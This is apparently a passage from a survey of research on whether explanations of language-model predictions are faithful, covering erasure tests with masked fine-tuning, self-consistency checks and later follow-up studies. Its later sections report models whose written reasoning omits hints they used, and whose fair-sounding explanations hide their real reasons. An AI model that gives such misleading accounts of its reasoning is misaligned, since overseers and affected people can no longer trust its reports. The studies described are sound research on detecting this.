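With masked fine-tuning, the inputs passed the in-distribution test in almost all cases. A few datasets failed at 100% masking, probably because the validation data contained very few fully masked texts. With ordinary fine-tuning, failures were common. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the inputs are in-distribution, since a statistical test can only fail to find a difference. Earlier erasure tests, however, had assumed their inputs were in-distribution without checking.

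After that, the erasure test needs no more training. The researchers mask the top 10% of tokens, recompute the importance scores on the masked text, mask another 10%, and repeat until all tokens are masked, using the same model throughout. The model can't learn to use the pattern of masked tokens as a clue, because it never trains on texts masked according to an explanation. Since this is also the model people will use, the researchers can test the explanation of a single prediction.

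Masked fine-tuning also makes it safer to use masking to produce explanations. Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and takes the change in the prediction as its score. This can miss redundant words. If "great" and "liked" each suffice for a positive prediction, masking either one alone changes little. Beam search looks for the order of masking that most damages the model's prediction. At each step it tries every remaining token and keeps the ten most damaging sequences so far. The number of model runs grows roughly with the square of the text's length, from at most about 2,000 for a 20-token sentence to at most about 160,000 for a 180-token review, so the researchers left out the datasets with long texts.

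### How a score can pass 100%

These are the RACU scores for RoBERTa on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, next to the earlier Recursive ROAR scores:

| Importance measure | With masked fine-tuning | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4% | 26.1% |
| Input times gradient, unsigned | 23.5% | 18.6% |
| Input times gradient, signed | −12.2% | not tested |
| Integrated gradient, unsigned | 45.3% | 32.9% |
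| Integrated gradient, signed | 105.6% | not tested |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 54.9% | not tested |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3% | not tested |
| Beam search | 187.3% | not tested |

Signed measures separate the tokens that support an answer from those that count against it. Take the positive review "The plot is dull, but the acting is great." If "great" is masked first, "dull" is the only sentiment word left, and the model switches to negative. Masking every token would leave the model with nothing to go on, and always predicting the more common class is right 51% of the time on SST2. Masking only the supporting words makes the model confidently wrong, which takes accuracy far below the level that RACU treats as the minimum. In the invented example above, if masking 50% of the tokens by the explanation had reduced performance to 0.20 instead of 0.60, RACU would be 0.30/0.25, or 120%.

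On SST2, beam search's curve averages 56.4 points below the random one across all masking levels, which puts the model's average accuracy at roughly 25%.

### How much the results prove

Beam search picks its explanations using the same kind of score later used to evaluate them, so its 187.3% mostly shows that the search works. Leave-one-out has a milder version of the same advantage. Madsen and colleagues see this as a strength because, if the erasure test defines faithfulness, the best explanation is the one that does best on it. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of such methods, lists several definitions that are not equivalent, including how well a model does when it sees only the top-ranked features. Testing beam search's explanations that way would be more informative, because the search did not optimise for it.

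The rise in the gradient's score from 26.1% to 40.4% is weak evidence that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. The 26.1% is the Recursive ROAR score from the 2021 paper, which used a much smaller version of the dataset (6,579 training sentences instead of 53,879) and a different measure of performance. On bAbI-2, the data and scoring were nearly the same, and the gradient's score rose from 57.8% to 96.3%. However, label leakage mostly affected the bAbI tasks, so part of this gain may have come because the test no longer underestimates the explanations. Madsen and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real improvement in faithfulness, because running their test on an ordinary RoBERTa would bring back the out-of-distribution problem.

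In his thesis, Madsen goes further and says that masked fine-tuning can produce "consistently faithful explanations", whereas faithfulness had previously depended on the model and task. In the paper's main table, the scores for leave-one-out and beam search support this claim on both datasets. The scores for signed input times gradient do not, at −12.2% on SST2 and 65.7% on bAbI-2. The experiments also used only two sizes of RoBERTa, while the earlier difference between models was between RoBERTa and an LSTM.

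Madsen and colleagues demonstrated the method only for classification with masked language models, and left models that write text one token at a time to future work. The method also can't help a court find out why an existing model harmed someone, because fine-tuning that model again would produce a different one. Helping courts in such cases was one of Madsen's own arguments for post-hoc explanations.

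### Erasure tests since 2024

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) separately developed a similar method, *F-Fidelity*, that works on models that have already been trained. They fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then test an explanation by removing a random selection of the highlighted tokens, never more than the copy has learned to handle. To check the test itself, they made explanation methods progressively worse by adding random errors, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than older tests did on images, time series and text. Madsen's 2024 paper lacks this kind of direct check, and the result supports his view that models need practice with masks. However, F-Fidelity measures how faithful an explanation is to the fine-tuned copy rather than to the original model.

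Other researchers still use simpler versions. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) compares the effect of setting top-ranked features to zero with that of zeroing random ones. The paper's new model loses more performance than a standard one when its top features are zeroed, which the paper treats as a sign of greater faithfulness. The new model may just be more fragile, unless both models have learned to handle zeros equally well. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from transcripts, masks tokens in two orders, one signed and one unsigned. This avoids the unfair comparison in Madsen's table, where only signed measures can exceed 100%.

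Steerling-8B takes masked training furthest. Earlier work fine-tuned models of at most 355 million parameters, while Steerling has 8 billion and was trained from scratch. Madsen and colleagues define a prompt token's importance as the change in the output's score when a mask replaces the token. This is the leave-one-out measure, but they compute integrated gradient instead. On SST2, leave-one-out was clearly more faithful than integrated gradient, at 171.3% against 105.6%, but integrated gradient used an all-zeros baseline there, whereas Steerling uses the mask. An erasure test on Steerling would show whether the mask baseline makes integrated gradient as faithful as leave-one-out.

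## Whether language models explain themselves faithfully

Chatbots readily explain their answers, often without being asked. Madsen's position paper named self-explaining models as one possible new paradigm, and there is some reason for hope. Older methods for producing counterfactuals often relied on a second model, which was trained on human-written explanations and was almost independent of the classifier being explained. In a self-explanation, a language model explains its own output, so the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation. The model could in principle draw on the process behind its answer, or simulate it.

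In his thesis, Madsen extends the position paper's concern that training rewards plausible explanations to the stage where people choose between a chatbot's possible responses. These people can't see inside the chatbot and may prefer explanations that sound fair. Training on that preference could produce a model whose explanations hide unfair behaviour.

### The self-consistency check

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) proposed a test that requires only chat access to the model. They question the model again in a new session to see whether it behaves as its explanation implies.

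In the paper's opening example, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, is asked whether a candidate with a bachelor's degree in biology is a good fit for a senior software engineering job, and it answers no. The user then asks for an edit of at most five words that would change the answer to yes, and the model changes the degree to a BSc in computer science. In a new session, the user pastes in the edited résumé and repeats the original question. The model answers yes, so the explanation counts as faithful. The test uses a new session because, in the old one, the user's request for a résumé that would get a yes might by itself have led the model to give that answer.

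The study covers three kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | The model's task | Answer that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Edit the text so that the answer changes | The requested new answer |
| Feature attribution | List the words without which it could not answer; the researchers then mask them | "Unknown" |
| Redaction | Mask those words itself | "Unknown" |

Every classification prompt includes "unknown" as an option and a warning that words may be missing. Other researchers had asked ChatGPT to rate its confidence as a number, but the ratings were poorly calibrated, and ChatGPT tended to refuse to label texts with missing words. Madsen and colleagues used such refusals as their measurement.

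They also discarded every text the model misclassified. Suppose a model classifies a positive review as negative. The counterfactual prompt is written as if the model had classified it correctly, so it requests a negative version. The model already classifies the review as negative, so it can pass by returning it unchanged. Discarding misclassified texts prevents these false passes, but it leaves explanations of mistakes untested, and those explanations matter most to people harmed by a model's mistakes.

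### Results for models from 2023

Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), all released in 2023. The four datasets were IMDB film reviews, simple bAbI puzzles, multiple-choice questions about stories (MCTest), and pairs of texts where the task is to judge whether one follows from the other (RTE). The score is the share of explanations that pass.

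No model was consistently reliable. The larger Llama 2 wrote faithful counterfactuals only for film reviews, and its feature attributions, which list the important words, were faithful only for the puzzles and the text pairs. For film reviews, Llama 2's most faithful explanations were counterfactuals, Mistral's were feature attributions, and the larger Falcon's were redactions. Mistral was far better than any other model at listing the words that mattered in a review, although two of the others were much larger. Larger models usually did better, but the larger Falcon did worse than the smaller one at redacting the puzzles, in which only a person and a place matter.

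Madsen and colleagues also varied the prompts for the larger Llama 2. They used a different word for the placeholder, asked for "the opposite" without naming it, or asked how "you" or "a human" would classify the text. They had thought "you" might matter if the model could simulate itself, but it made little difference. The changes had a clear effect only on multiple-choice questions, where "the opposite" can mean several answers.

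A failed check doesn't prove that a model is unable to explain itself, since another prompt might have worked. Madsen and colleagues accept this, but argue that ordinary users won't experiment with prompts, so even one natural wording that produces unfaithful explanations is a serious problem. They conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

The researchers left out GPT-4, then among the best models, for two reasons. OpenAI kept updating its models and the researchers could not stay on one version, so nobody could have reproduced the results. The licence also contained an unlimited indemnity clause, so they might have been liable if they had shown that the explanations were unfaithful and this had damaged the company. They did not think they could be unbiased under that risk.

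### What a pass proves

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this type measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not whether its explanations are faithful. Agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another, and the two might still agree. A revised version of the paper lists Madsen's study among those with this limitation. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several earlier tests on the same models and data, the smaller Llama 2's scores on one dataset ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. Some of that spread is expected, because some tests examine reasoning written before the answer and others examine explanations written after it.

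Madsen and colleagues mention this argument in a single sentence and don't answer it directly. Elsewhere, they say that a model might not need to know anything about itself. If it imitates people well enough both when it classifies a text and when it edits one, its explanations will be consistent "and thus faithful". The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means. For Madsen, an explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts what the model does.

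That is a reasonable standard for the résumé. The second session shows that changing the degree is enough to change the answer, whoever suggested the edit. But then the explanation is trustworthy only because of the check, which few users will run.

A pass can also be uninformative. One review in the study's appendix calls a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly awful. The researchers asked Llama 2 to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, but it wrote an entirely new, glowing one. Llama 2 then classified the new review as positive, which counted as a pass, but the new review doesn't show which words had made the original negative.

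Lists of words can be too long in the same way. For a news item about the storage limit of Microsoft's Hotmail, Llama 2 listed eight terms, including the rivals Google, Yahoo and Lycos, and passed. When the model did the redacting, it left "Microsoft" and "storage capacity" in place and still answered "unknown", so it had not needed to list those two.

Madsen's earlier erasure tests compared an explanation with random masking, but this check has no such comparison. A model that answered "unknown" whenever a text contained a few placeholders would score 100% for any list of words. In response to the worry that placeholders are out-of-distribution, Madsen and colleagues point out that redaction and feature attribution gave similar results, and that in redaction the model writes the placeholders itself. This is weak reassurance, because following an instruction to insert placeholders is different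 from having learned to read text that contains them.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how uninformative passing a test can be. They gave seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, small prediction tasks, such as using a house's floor area and number of rooms to guess whether it costs more than $1.5 million. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could collect a model's answer to every input and find the smallest change that would flip a given answer.

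When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, o3 passed every time, but often by using extreme values. For a house above $1.5 million, it chose the largest available value for every feature in 46% of cases: four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer gives almost no idea of where the model's prediction changes. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. In a task about people's incomes, the average pass rate fell from 97% to 36%.

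Madsen and colleagues thought that their check could not be applied to free-form explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts the check to such explanations by editing one so that it supports a different answer, then giving it to the model with the original question in a new session. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. This test may measure how easily the model is swayed, since a model that accepted any explanation it was given would always pass.

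### Training models to explain themselves

Madsen and colleagues suggested training a model to give one kind of faithful explanation and then testing it on the others. If those improved too, the model would probably have learned something general, which would give more reason to trust its free-form explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) ran such an experiment in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*.

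Nobody can write the correct explanations for such training, so they calculated approximate ones from the model's behaviour:

1. They scored each word of a text by leave-one-out.
2. They took the word with the largest effect and built a one-word explanation from it. For "I hate waking up early", the explanation could name "hate", mask it, or replace it with "love".
3. They trained the model on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original training so that it would keep its other abilities.
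4. They applied the self-consistency check to about 5,000 new texts, counting an explanation as faithful if the edit changed the model's answer.

The models were two sizes of Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2. These are the pass rates for the larger one, with 13 billion parameters, before and after training:

| Task | Feature attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
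| Does one sentence follow from another? | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
| Topic of news items | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both model sizes, 15 of the 18 scores rose. The scores are low partly because changing one word often isn't enough to change an answer. On the tweets, even the explanations built for the larger model's training passed only 30% to 44% of the time. Training on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, brought little or no improvement.

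As Madsen had hoped, training on one kind of explanation also improved others. On the tweets, a model trained only to name the important word became better at redactions and counterfactuals. Transfer to new tasks was less reliable. Training a model to name words in tweets raised its score for naming words by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news, but models trained on redactions or counterfactuals did poorly on tasks they had not been trained on.

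Some of the improvement may come from the model getting worse at the task. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but the larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after it learned to name important words. A less accurate model may change its answer more easily whichever word is missing, and the study doesn't compare the named words with random ones. Lower accuracy can't explain the largest gain, which was in counterfactuals for news items, because accuracy there stayed at about 82%.

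Doi and colleagues also considered whether the models had only learned a trick that works on the test. They found that a model trained on tweets picked out emotional words and negations in tweets, but names such as "Iraq" and "Google" in news items. They took this as a sign of a more general ability. However, a person guessing which word mattered would choose much the same words. A better test would be to train one model on the words that mattered to a different model. If that worked equally well, the improvement would have little to do with self-knowledge.

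### Do models know more about themselves than others do?

Larger models pass Madsen's check more often. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, applied it to ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They requested the opposite of the model's own answer, which avoids the problem that led Madsen to discard mistakes. The pass rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

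Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues infer that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But a larger model may just classify and edit text more as a person would, in which case it would pass without any information about how it makes decisions. Another of their results supports Madsen's doubt about plausibility. When the researchers had models identify the key evidence before editing, the edits came closer to people's choices, but the pass rate often fell.

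A fairer test of self-knowledge compares a model's explanations with ones that another model writes for the same answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this as part of a study of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict what it will say about a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

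gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so their explanations did contain useful information about their behaviour. Averaged over the best models in each family, a model's own explanations consistently scored higher than those by models from other families, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, on scores of 30% to 36%. Explanations from other families therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

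Direct tests of introspection have given conflicting results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning knowledge that an outside observer could not get from the same evidence. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two earlier kinds of experiment and found weaker evidence of introspection than others had claimed. In one, models had to predict labels based on their own internal states, but classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In the other, models had to notice when researchers had tampered with those states, but they could not reliably distinguish tampering from a change to the input.

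A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. Models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that such tests become less useful as models improve, because newer models are swayed by the hints less often.

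Their own method also found explanations that misled all five predicting models. These made up about 6% to 9% of the total for the leading models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

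This looks like the problem Madsen worried about, where a fair-sounding explanation hides a model's real reasons, but it was not the general pattern. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were no more common for changes to sex, race or age, and more common for changes to education and occupation. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. The tests gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so they don't show whether the results would hold for a model that had one.
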